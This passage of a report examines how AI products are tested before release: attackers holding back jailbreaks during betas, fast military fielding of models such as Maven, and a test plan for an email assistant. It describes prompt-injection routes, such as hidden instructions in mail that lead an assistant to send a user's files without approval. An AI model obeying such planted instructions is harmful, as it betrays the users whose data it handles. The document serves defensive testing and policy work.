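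The company and the government also did not agree in advance on what should stop the rollout. If they had settled before launch how severe a jailbreak must be to justify pausing access, they would have had less to argue about on 12 June. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity only after the suspension.

### Why a quiet beta is weak evidence

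A patient attacker who finds a jailbreak during a beta might wait to use it, because using it then risks losing it to a patch. So even if the developer sees no serious attacks in a month-long beta, attackers may already have found jailbreaks.

Let *v* be what an attack is worth during the beta, *V* what it will be worth after full release, and *d* the chance that the developer fixes the vulnerability before then even if the attacker holds back. An attacker expects to gain more by waiting if (1 − *d*) × *V* is greater than *v*. For a prompt injection that steals from users, the value might be proportional to the number of users. In that case, if the beta has 10,000 users and the full release will have 10 million, *V* is a thousand times *v*, and waiting is better unless the chance of a fix exceeds 99.9%. Attackers have more reason to hurry if they need money now or fear that a competitor will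 use the same vulnerability first.

The quiet month is more reassuring if attackers were likely to reveal themselves during it. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that some attacker has a serious jailbreak. If such an attacker would have a 90% chance of using it visibly during the beta, a quiet month lowers the developer's estimate to 9%. If that chance were 10%, the estimate would fall only to 47%.

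Adding more beta users doesn't solve this problem, because the rule of three holds only if later sessions resemble those in the beta. A patient attacker can send ordinary requests during the beta to learn how the system responds, and save the attack until the beta is over.

Developers can at least test whether they would notice an attack by having their own red-teamers attack the beta without warning the people who monitor it. If the monitors catch only 30% of these test attacks and find no real attacks in a month, up to about ten real attacks could still have taken place, by the same rule of three. Paying outsiders for the jailbreaks they report also helps, because it gives some of them a reason to report a jailbreak instead of saving it. Payment will do little to persuade an attacker who expects to earn more by using the jailbreak after launch.

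## What happens when military operations are the first full test?

The US military wants to be able to field new commercial AI models within a month of their public release. That leaves little time to test a model inside the military system it will run in, so its first test with real operators, data and opponents may come during a war. As with a civilian beta release, the test puts some people at risk without their consent, but in a war that risk includes being killed.

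### What the US rules require

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, signed an AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) tells its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange a delivery schedule with AI companies so that the military can field their newest models "within 30 days of public release". The department must also treat support for this pace as a primary criterion when it buys models. The office therefore has to make fast deployment possible, but commanders do not have to use every new model by day 30. The strategy does not prohibit testing a model during those 30 days, or earlier if the vendor gives access.

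The strategy also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules the department made for itself. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with network approvals, contracting and hiring. He said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

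The board can't waive a law, so any test required by statute is still mandatory. That protects some programmes better than others. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, asks in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) whether new explicit requirements are needed to guarantee independent test oversight of fast-track and classified programmes.

Hegseth wants monthly figures on how fast the priority projects deploy AI, measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions, and benchmarks for models' "objectivity". The public text of the strategy includes no measure of how well a model resists attack.

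President Trump added a second set of rules on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum calls for advanced models "without delay", but it also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI across the national security agencies. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough or who can stop a deployment.

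The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The public may never see these methods, because the officials only have to publish them "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress pays for it.

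*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a commentary in War on the Rocks, mistakenly says that the June memorandum requires the military to deploy new models within a month. The memorandum sets no deadline for deploying a model. The 30-day aim comes from the January strategy.

### Who is left to test independently?

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests that show whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after several weapons failed in testing or in combat. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gave the office seven days to issue the dismissal notices and ended its contractor support. Hegseth called the lost functions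 redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Sources disagree about how big the office was before the reorganisation. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a total of 94 staff, while a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a GAO review for a figure of 126. The authorised civilian posts in the table from that review add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, about half the May total. The cyber assessment programme, probably the part of the office closest to testing against a hostile attacker, went from ten posts to five and then back up to nine.

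The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. GAO found several causes, so the staff cuts may not explain all of the drop. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented flaws. They have an interest in a larger office, but GAO also concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity. When the support contract stopped, staff lost access to test data for about two months.

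Outsiders can also see less. According to the Office of Senator Warren, the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. The letter also cites GAO's finding that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes in February.

Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-department team to evaluate AI, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for AI oversight in its defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that none of the three existed, though their deadlines had passed. This is less certain than the staffing figures, because it rests on a commentary and the department could have begun the work without announcing it. They also report that the department's Responsible AI Office, which had started to build clearer testing processes, lost staff, and that the department relies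 on vendors' benchmarks.

### What the Maven figures can and can't show

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to use AI to search drone video for objects. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes this object detection from the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform built by the software company Palantir. The platform combines the detections with many other kinds of data and lets operators select a target, compare available weapons and order a strike. It also includes Anthropic's language model, Claude. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson says that language models speed up decisions but don't find targets in images.

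Kane and Chaudhry give the latest public accuracy figures, which date from 2024. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) and GZERO Media (2026) report on the scale of use since then.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for Maven, 84% for human analysts | Objects identified correctly in the 18th Airborne Corps' 2024 evaluations | Which kinds of error occurred, and how later versions perform |
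| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran on the first day, with Maven's help | How many of them Maven identified, and how many were correct |
| 13,000 in about a month (O'Connor) or 38 days (Kane and Chaudhry) | Targets or strikes in the Iran campaign | The same |
| 5,000 a day | Targets the system can process with language models, up from 1,000 | How closely people check each one |

Multiplying the 40% error rate by the 13,000 strikes doesn't give the number that hit the wrong thing. Many of the targets were fixed sites that analysts had listed long before the war, so no detector had to find them. People are also supposed to review the detector's findings before a strike.

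The type of error matters too. Suppose a detector misclassifies 40 of 100 vehicles. Its accuracy is 60% whether the 40 are tanks it missed or buses it labelled as tanks. The army loses opportunities when the detector misses tanks, but when it labels buses as tanks, someone may order a strike on them.

Accuracy also depends heavily on location. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book about Maven, models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The 2024 result therefore can't predict Maven's accuracy in Iran, even for the same version of the software. It also doesn't measure how people and software perform together, which could be better or worse than either alone.

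High volume isn't evidence of accuracy, and may even lower it by leaving less time for review. If 20 analysts were on duty at all times, 5,000 targets a day would leave less than six minutes of one analyst's time for each target. The real number of reviewers isn't public, but Manson told GZERO Media that the speed is eroding the military's ability to cross-check.

### Ordinary error and hostile manipulation

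On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many people suspected AI was to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said that human analysts had failed to notice or record that part of a naval compound had become a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database.

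*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a later account, gives AI a larger role. It relays a Bloomberg report about an unreleased Pentagon review, which reportedly lists overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan openly criticizes the administration, and his headline is stronger than his summary of the review supports.

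None of these accounts suggests that Iran tampered with anything. The strike was an ordinary error. A red team attacking the AI model would probably not have prevented it, but comparing the database with current maps might have.

Hostile manipulation requires different tests because the opponent chooses the input. The simplest kind is camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Camouflage also fools people, but an attack on the model itself exploits a weakness that a human viewer may not share. For example, a pattern can make a detector overlook a truck in plain sight. The National Academies' 2023 report on testing AI for the US Air Force also covers attacks on a model's training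 data.

Such attacks may be harder in the field than in a laboratory. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, judged that many attacks meant to hide objects from military detectors are impractical, because the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the model and a workable way to put the attack in front of the sensor. Older methods of deception are often cheaper and work better. Maven should be even harder to fool with a painted pattern, since it can draw on radar and intercepted signals as well as images.

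RAND's conclusion is less reassuring for language models, which its study didn't cover. Maven's language tools can work with documents that users upload, and CSIS describes assistants that can answer analysts' questions about them. An opponent who expects the US to capture or intercept a document could put a prompt injection in it, without needing paint or knowing the camera angle. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to Maven, but the possibility is a reason to include prompt injection in the tests.

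If the military uses a model that is also sold to the public, an opponent can practise attacks on the commercial version without access to the classified network. Some of those attacks may also work on the military system, despite the differences between the two.

### What combat doesn't test

An opponent has many chances to attack the system during 13,000 strikes, but it may have good reason to hold back. A country that has found a way to hide its missile launchers from a detector gains little by using it to save one truck. It does better to wait until it needs to hide all of them at once. So if nobody notices an attack during a campaign, or during a beta test, that is only weak evidence that an opponent has none saved.

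Military operations also often fail to reveal whether the system was right. Destroying a building also destroys much of the evidence of what was in it. If the detector missed a vehicle, the analysts may never learn it was there. If investigators could establish the truth about 5% of 13,000 strikes, or 650, and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be almost 0.5% by the rule of three. That would mean about 60 mistaken strikes in the whole campaign.

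Even that assumes the 650 strikes are a random sample, and they wouldn't be. The school in Minab drew attention from journalists, Congress and human rights groups because so many children died there. Nobody will investigate a misidentified shed in the desert as thoroughly. Independent researchers can fill some gaps, but slowly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which reported finding no evidence that early military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, did not appear until November 2026.

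To explain a bad strike, investigators also need records of which version of the model was running, what data it received, what it recommended and what the reviewer changed. Without these, they can't tell an attack from an ordinary error, or an attack that nobody had tested for from a weakness that someone had accepted. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct, but as outsiders they can't know what classified logs exist. If the logs are good, the programme could learn from them, but nobody outside could check its conclusions. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, which is equally hard to check.

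Exercises avoid some of these problems. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. Organisers can place the targets themselves, so they know the right answers, and can order a red team to use its best attack instead of saving it. But exercises can't fully reproduce the confusion of a war or a real opponent's ideas.

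### The case for speed

Slow approval can leave the department with an outdated model. Before a system can run on a government network, it needs a security approval called an authority to operate. Kane and Chaudhry report that one approval can take 12 to 18 months, and that in a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported getting one in under six. If a vendor releases a new model every four months, three or four newer ones will be out by the time the department approves the one it reviewed. The department then has to give troops the older model or start reviewing again.

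Delay also means continuing to work the old way. Before Maven, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS quotes an assessment in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. A commander who waits 18 months for such a tool may lose soldiers it could have saved. Delay may also harm civilians. Albergotti points out that an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have identified the school in Minab, and software can do both for thousands of sites.

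Some problems are discovered only when a system is in use. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms weren't adapted to snow or to the tanks they had to find. Manson describes how the Americans gathered new images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. A long approval process for each version would have prevented such a quick update.

Frequent updates can make saved attacks less useful. If each monthly update has a 30% chance of breaking an opponent's hidden attack, the attack has about a 12% chance of surviving six updates. An update can also introduce a new weakness, so fast updates still need testing.

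Many years of testing don't guarantee safety either, if the tests leave out the situation that arises in war. In 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries, which had decades of testing behind them, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three crew members. Kane and Chaudhry use the case to argue for finding out how a system fails before fielding it, since operators had learned to trust the largely automatic batteries.

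### Faster network approval, with a separate test of capability

Kane and Chaudhry propose speeding up network accreditation while protecting capability evaluation. Accreditation determines whether a system would put its host network at risk. Capability evaluation tests whether the system does what the vendor claims, in which conditions, and how it fails. A targeting model that is safe for the network could still mistake buses for tanks.

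For models that change often, one proposal would make provisional accreditation the default and require continuous monitoring in use. A one-time review describes a fixed configuration, which may be out of date before the paperwork is finished. Every model would still have to pass a separate capability evaluation, however quickly it was accredited. Independent testers would compare the model's accuracy with that of human analysts on classified data, try to mislead it with prompt injection, and measure how carefully operators check its output at wartime speed. They would repeat the adversarial tests on each new version.

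The division makes sense because the two delays have different causes. Much of the wait for accreditation comes from a process designed for software that rarely changes, so the department can shorten the wait by changing the process. Capability evaluation is slow because there aren't enough people, test data and methods, a shortage that waivers can't fix.

Prompt injection concerns both teams, though, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction to copy files is a danger to the network and a failure of the model. If each team assumes the other has tested for this, neither will, so one of them needs explicit responsibility for it.

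The second gate could also become as slow as the first. If evaluators need four months to test each model and a new model comes out every four months, troops will always be a version behind. Testers could reduce the delay by starting before public release, if vendors let them, and by automating the tests that don't need an expert. The gate also needs legal protection, because if it exists only as department policy, the Barrier Removal Board could waive it as a non-statutory requirement.

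## What should testing before release cover?

A team responsible for prompt injection also needs a test plan that specifies what to test and when to stop. Developers should write the plan before they see any results, because it is tempting to lower a pass mark that the product has just missed.

Suppose a small company is building an email assistant on a commercial language model. The assistant reads incoming mail and attachments, searches the user's mailbox, and can send messages. The company has eight weeks until launch and two experienced testers, one of whom also knows conventional software security.

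### Attackers, harms and routes

The plan begins by identifying who might attack and what harm they could do. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* argues for starting there on the grounds that clear problem statements have driven progress in many other parts of machine learning.

The assistant's most likely attacker is a stranger who knows the user's address and hides instructions in a message. The assistant might then forward private mail or send a false invoice in the user's name. Other possible attackers are a user who wants help writing scam emails, a thief with a stolen password, and one of the company's own employees. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) write that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. They also recommend deciding early what the system must never do. The company decides that its assistant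 must never send anything the user hasn't approved.

If the company had copied its list of harms from the largest developers, it might have missed the risk of leaking a customer's mail. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, and such a leak doesn't fit any of these categories.

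The testers then list every route an attacker could use to reach the assistant. Message text and attachments are obvious, but the model also reads subject lines, calendar invitations, saved memories and the user's own requests. The list should also include the surrounding software, such as the program that extracts text from attachments, the login system and the code that sends mail.

### Why testing the model alone is too narrow

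AI red teams often leave out a system's ordinary software, although real attackers use whichever part of the system is weakest. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional security red-teaming. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the security papers described attacks on an AI component.

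Sinha and colleagues also point out that secure parts can combine into an insecure system. Suppose the email assistant asks for approval before it writes to anyone outside the user's address book, and a separate feature adds everyone who writes to the user to that address book. Each feature works as designed, but together they let a stranger get into the address book by sending one harmless email, then use a prompt injection to make the assistant send them files without approval. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this problem, because it comes from how the two features interact.

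The right controls can also make a secure system out of insecure parts. This matters to a company that buys its model and can't retrain it. Many software vulnerabilities can be fixed with a small code change, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend designs that don't depend on the model being perfectly secure.

Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to begin even earlier. They distinguish tests of the model from red-teaming of the whole system, which they divide into seven stages from the first idea to retirement. In the first stage, the red team asks whether the product needs AI. The email company could also ask whether its assistant needs to send messages or only draft them. That decision is much easier to change in the first week than in the seventh.

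Testing before release should involve both security testers and people skilled at manipulating language models, since someone who finds flaws in login code may be no good at manipulating a model. Both kinds of tester can work from one plan. Some researchers, who also note this difference in skills, think AI needs its own reporting centres and bug bounties because security's existing structures would hold back a field that changes so fast, but the difference in skills is not a reason to separate the work.

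### The plan for the email assistant

The company spends the first week on its lists and pass conditions, and the second on the backtest. The testers search for new attacks in weeks three to five, with 240 hours to divide among the routes. Engineers make fixes in week six, the testers try to break them in week seven, and the company decides whether to release the model in week eight.

| Attack route | Backtest | New attack search | Pass condition | Evidence kept |
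|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of incoming mail | 400 stored injections, 30 runs each | 80 hours, plus an automated search | Nothing leaves the mailbox without approval, even if the model follows the injection | Full transcripts, model version, settings |
| Attachments | The same injections in 12 file types | 60 hours, including the text extractor | The same, for every file type on offer at launch | The files and the text extracted from them |
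| Memory, calendar and contacts | Few past attacks exist, so testers adapt some from email | 40 hours, spread over two weeks to catch delayed effects | No outside text causes an unapproved action in a later session | Dated copies of the memory and address book |
| The user's own requests | 200 stored jailbreaks | 30 hours | No jailbreak works on 75% or more of the harmful test requests | Requests, answers and scores |
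| Login and sending software | Past bugs in the company's code | 30 hours of conventional security testing | The software refuses every unapproved message | Code version and server logs |

Before the search begins, the testers and the company agree on rules of engagement for what the testers may attack and how. Here, the testers may use only test accounts filled with invented mail.

The backtest should include adapted versions of old attacks, not just word-for-word copies. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks for FAR.AI's tests because developers patch the exact wording of well-known attacks, while the underlying technique may still work. The company runs its backtest on the version it plans to release, with the final filters and permissions, and repeats it if engineers change anything.

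The pass conditions for injections allow the model to be fooled, because the company can't buy a model that is never fooled. In December 2026, the best model on Gray Swan's public tracker followed a hidden instruction within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and the worst did so 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If the email assistant had the same 2.3% rate, an attacker who tried 15 attacks on each of 1,000 users would hijack about 23 assistants.

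Testers can check what happens next by replacing the model with a simple program that obeys every instruction it reads. If the sending software works, this program can't send a message without the user's approval.

The users then become the weak point, because people who have to approve 40 messages a day may stop reading them. To test this, the company can show each of 60 volunteers a day's worth of drafts, including one written by a hijacked assistant. Even if nobody approves the bad draft, the true approval rate for such drafts could be as high as 5%, by the rule of three.

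### Fixing, retesting and recording the gaps

Suppose the 240-hour search finds three serious attacks. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming without follow-up "merely a performative exercise", and they recommend tracking each finding, ranking it by risk, fixing it and checking that the fix hasn't caused new problems.

Sinha and colleagues recommend tracking prompt injection as a class of weakness and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it. The engineers can then mark an attack as fixed while the class stays open. Timm and colleagues suggest turning each successful jailbreak into a reusable template, which the company can add to its regression suite.

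In week seven, the two testers spend 80 hours attacking the fixed version. The company also gives the old and new versions the same 3,000 ordinary email tasks to check that the fixes haven't made the assistant refuse invoices or lose attachments.

Finding no new attacks in those 80 hours would be weak evidence that new attacks have become harder to find, though the company will probably conclude that the fixes worked. Even if the fixes stopped the three known attacks, the testers might still be able to find new ones as easily as before. The first search found one attack every 80 hours on average, and at that rate the testers would have a 37% chance of finding none in 80 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, they would need to search for about 240 hours without finding an attack.

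The company should also record what nobody tested. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing covers only English, so a company that tested only in English should say so, especially if it sells the assistant in Brazil. The record should also list any untested file types, phone apps and connections to other services, and any changes made after the last test.

### When to stop searching

Testers who report "no attack found" should describe their effort, because the same words could follow an intern's afternoon or a month's work by specialists. For the email assistant, they could report that two experienced testers with access to the source code and logs spent 80 hours and $16,000 attacking a named version and found no way to send unapproved mail. Readers could then compare those testers with a likely attacker.

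Testers can also measure security by the average cost of finding an attack. Let *t* be the hours of searching and *w* the cost of one hour, including pay and computing. If the testers find *k* attacks, each costs about *w* × *t*/*k* to find. If they find none, the average cost is above *w* × *t*/3 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three for search time.

At $200 an hour, the three attacks in the first search cost an average of $16,000 each to find. Searching the fixed version for 80 hours found no attacks, which puts the average cost of finding one at about $5,300 or more. This figure is a minimum that a longer search could raise, so it doesn't mean that the fixes made the assistant easier to attack.

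That minimum applies to attackers with the same skills and access as the testers. Most outsiders can't read the source code, so they would probably pay more, while someone with a better idea might pay much less. The figure also covers only the first discovery of an attack, and copying one after it is published costs almost nothing. A minimum of $5,300 offers little reassurance if a finance director's mailbox is worth $50,000 to a thief.

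The testers have to choose their stopping rule before they start. Stopping after the first week without a finding is a poor rule, because such a week will eventually come however weak the assistant is. Suppose the assistant has so many weaknesses that one tester finds a new attack every 40 hours on average, no matter how many have already been found. Any 40-hour week then has a 37% chance of producing no findings. A tester who stops after 40 hours without a finding will have found fewer than two attacks on average, and another week of searching would have been just as productive as the first.

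A fixed budget avoids this problem. The company can also decide in advance to stop early and return the product to the engineers if the search goes badly, for example if testers find five serious attacks. Stopping early because the search is going well would bring the problem back.

### Release, staged release or delay

Before testing begins, the company decides what it will do for each possible result. If any attack can make the assistant send mail without approval, the company delays the launch. If attacks can only make the assistant write a misleading summary, it releases the assistant to 500 customers first and watches for that failure. It releases the assistant to everyone only if the assistant meets every pass condition and nothing on the list of untested features could send mail.

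Outsiders also need a way to report what the testers missed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff find and report jailbreaks, so he has experience of the problem and a stake in it. Setting up a reporting address and promising not to sue people who use it in good faith costs the email company very little.

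### What is lost in two weeks

Suppose a competitor announces a similar product, and the company cuts its plan to ten working days. It spends two days on the lists and the backtest, three on the search, three on fixes, one on retesting and one on the decision. The testers now have 48 hours to search for attacks and 16 hours to attack the fixed version. The figures in the table are again illustrative.

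| Claim | After eight weeks | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops the stored attacks | Yes | Yes, because these tests run automatically |
| Minimum average cost of finding a new serious attack | $5,300 | $1,100, if the 16-hour retest is clean |
| Attachments can't trigger unapproved mail | Tested for 12 file types | Tested for 3 file types |
| Saved instructions don't cause trouble days later | Tested over two weeks | No claim |
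| The fixes stop new variants of the attacks | Testers spent a week trying to get past them | Testers had one day |
| Users notice a hijacked draft | At most 5% approve it | No claim |

If testers find an attack once every 80 hours on average, a 48-hour search has a 55% chance of finding none. The company would then have nothing to fix, and the testers could spend their last 16 hours on the same version. There is a 45% chance that they find nothing in all 64 hours. In that case, the company can correctly report a minimum cost of about $4,300, close to the $5,300 from the eight-week plan, even though the product still contains the attacks that the longer search would have found and fixed. Readers would need the history of findings and fixes, as well as the final figure, to tell the two products apart.

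Releasing a smaller product would be better than making the same claims on less evidence. The company can release a version that supports three file types, has no memory, and writes drafts but can't send them. Two weeks of testing covers much more of that product. The company can add sending after testing it.

### What published standards require

No outside standard covers everything a company's testing plan should include. Even for biological misuse, one of the best-studied dangers, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. That comparison can show improvement, but it doesn't show whether the new model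 is secure enough.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a listed set of jailbreaks. No known or easily found version of these jailbreaks must be able to reliably get usable help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. The list consists of the 67 building blocks behind FAR.AI's leaderboard and their combinations. A model that fails the standard lacks defences that other companies already use, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure.

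Half of the 360 test requests state a harmful purpose. The other half ask for technical information that has little innocent use, so an attacker can't make them look harmless just by leaving out the purpose. The email company could write its test requests the same way.

The standard doesn't cover agents or attacks that adapt to the model's answers, though FAR.AI plans to add adaptive attacks later. The tests also don't check whether dangerous answers are correct. Earlier research found that jailbroken models gave worse answers, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. They ran most models at high reasoning settings, which generally makes jailbreaks harder, so a pass is weaker evidence about the same model at a lower setting. All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass.

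The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, from autumn 2026, rates how serious a jailbreak is once somebody has found it, but doesn't cover how hard a developer should search for one. It resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July, after the dispute over Fable 5. The table compares the criteria in Anthropic's draft with the Forum's, as described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

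| Criterion | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains beyond existing tools | Highest for expert-level results, or for greatly speeding up experts | Highest when the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| How widely the jailbreak works | Lowest if it works on a single vulnerability | Lowest for one action or target, highest for two or more unrelated kinds of attack |
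| How easy it is to use | Higher when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill | Lowest if an expert must guide it, highest if a novice can automate an attack |
| How easy it is to find | Lowest if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Lowest if it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment |
| Overall rating | The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower | Severity and likelihood combine into a rating from low to critical |

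The Forum scores each criterion from zero to three and groups the first two as severity and the last two as likelihood. The biggest change from Anthropic's draft is how the scores combine. In the draft, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new automatically gets level 0. For all other jailbreaks, the draft adds the scores together, so one that offers a small gain can rise in the ranking because it is public and easy to use. In the Forum's version, the attacker's gain sets both a lower and an upper limit on the rating.

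Both versions measure the gain against tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak can be rated differently later. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software, which was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated level 0.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it favours developers who argue that a bypass exposed nothing new, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. Someone other than the developer should therefore check the comparison with existing tools. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

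Neither version would help the email company much, because a prompt injection that forwards a customer's mail does serious harm without giving the attacker any new hacking ability. The company needs its own scale, based on what data leaves the mailbox and whether anyone can undo the damage.

Some US government guidance is closer to the company's problem. Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, includes red-team exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems", as Majumdar and colleagues quote it. That supports testing the whole system, but the control applies to information systems in general and sets no pass mark for a language model. CAISI's 2025 account of its agent-hijacking tests is more specific, though it doesn't set a pass mark either. Following its example, the company could write new attacks for its own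 assistant, try them on tasks held back from the attackers, repeat them, and report each kind of harm separately.

Federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a process for benchmarking the most advanced models' capabilities, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The process is classified, so a small company can't copy its methods.

### Objections to the plan

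Once a test is public, developers can train their models to pass it. This is partly the aim of a minimum standard. FAR.AI wants developers to stop the attacks on its list and suggests using its method to generate training data. But models can overfit to the test, just as they can overfit to a backtest that engineers use too often.

Hiding or replacing part of the test also makes it harder to train a model on the test prompts. Scale Labs keeps a private set of prompts for its FORTRESS leaderboard. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, plans to publish its attacks as code that others can check and use to generate new examples. It also plans to review its list of attack types periodically. Testers usually have to send private prompts to the developer's servers, so the prompts don't stay private forever. Adaptive red-teaming is better because it has no fixed set of prompts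 to train on.

Stricter filters also block legitimate users. Testers can measure how often this happens, as the email company does with its 3,000 ordinary tasks. Scale Labs reports how often each model refuses harmless requests next to its score for harmful answers, so a developer can't hide that a cautious model refuses too much. But these measurements don't settle how many mistaken refusals are acceptable.

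Some requests can't be classified correctly from their text alone. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The high-risk dual use group includes breaking into a system to test its defences. Security professionals do this every day with permission, but a criminal may send exactly the same request. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Checking who the user is could solve much of this problem, though it would exclude people who can't prove their credentials.

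The objection that small developers can't pay is the hardest to answer. At $200 an hour, the testers' 320 hours of searching and retesting in the eight-week plan cost $64,000, and the 64 hours in the two-week plan cost $12,800.

Testing a model against known attacks is cheap, and some results are already public. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests and lets others reuse the results, so the email company can compare how well models resist prompt injection without running its own benchmark. If the company connects to a hosted model, it also benefits from the supplier's safeguards. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest of these appear to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement, which a small company could hardly match. A company that downloads an open model and runs it itself has to provide its own filters.

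The company's approval screen, address book and sending software exist only in its product, so nobody else will test how they work together. The company has to pay skilled people to do this by attacking the finished assistant. It can reduce the cost by leaving out automatic sending, but that makes the product less useful.
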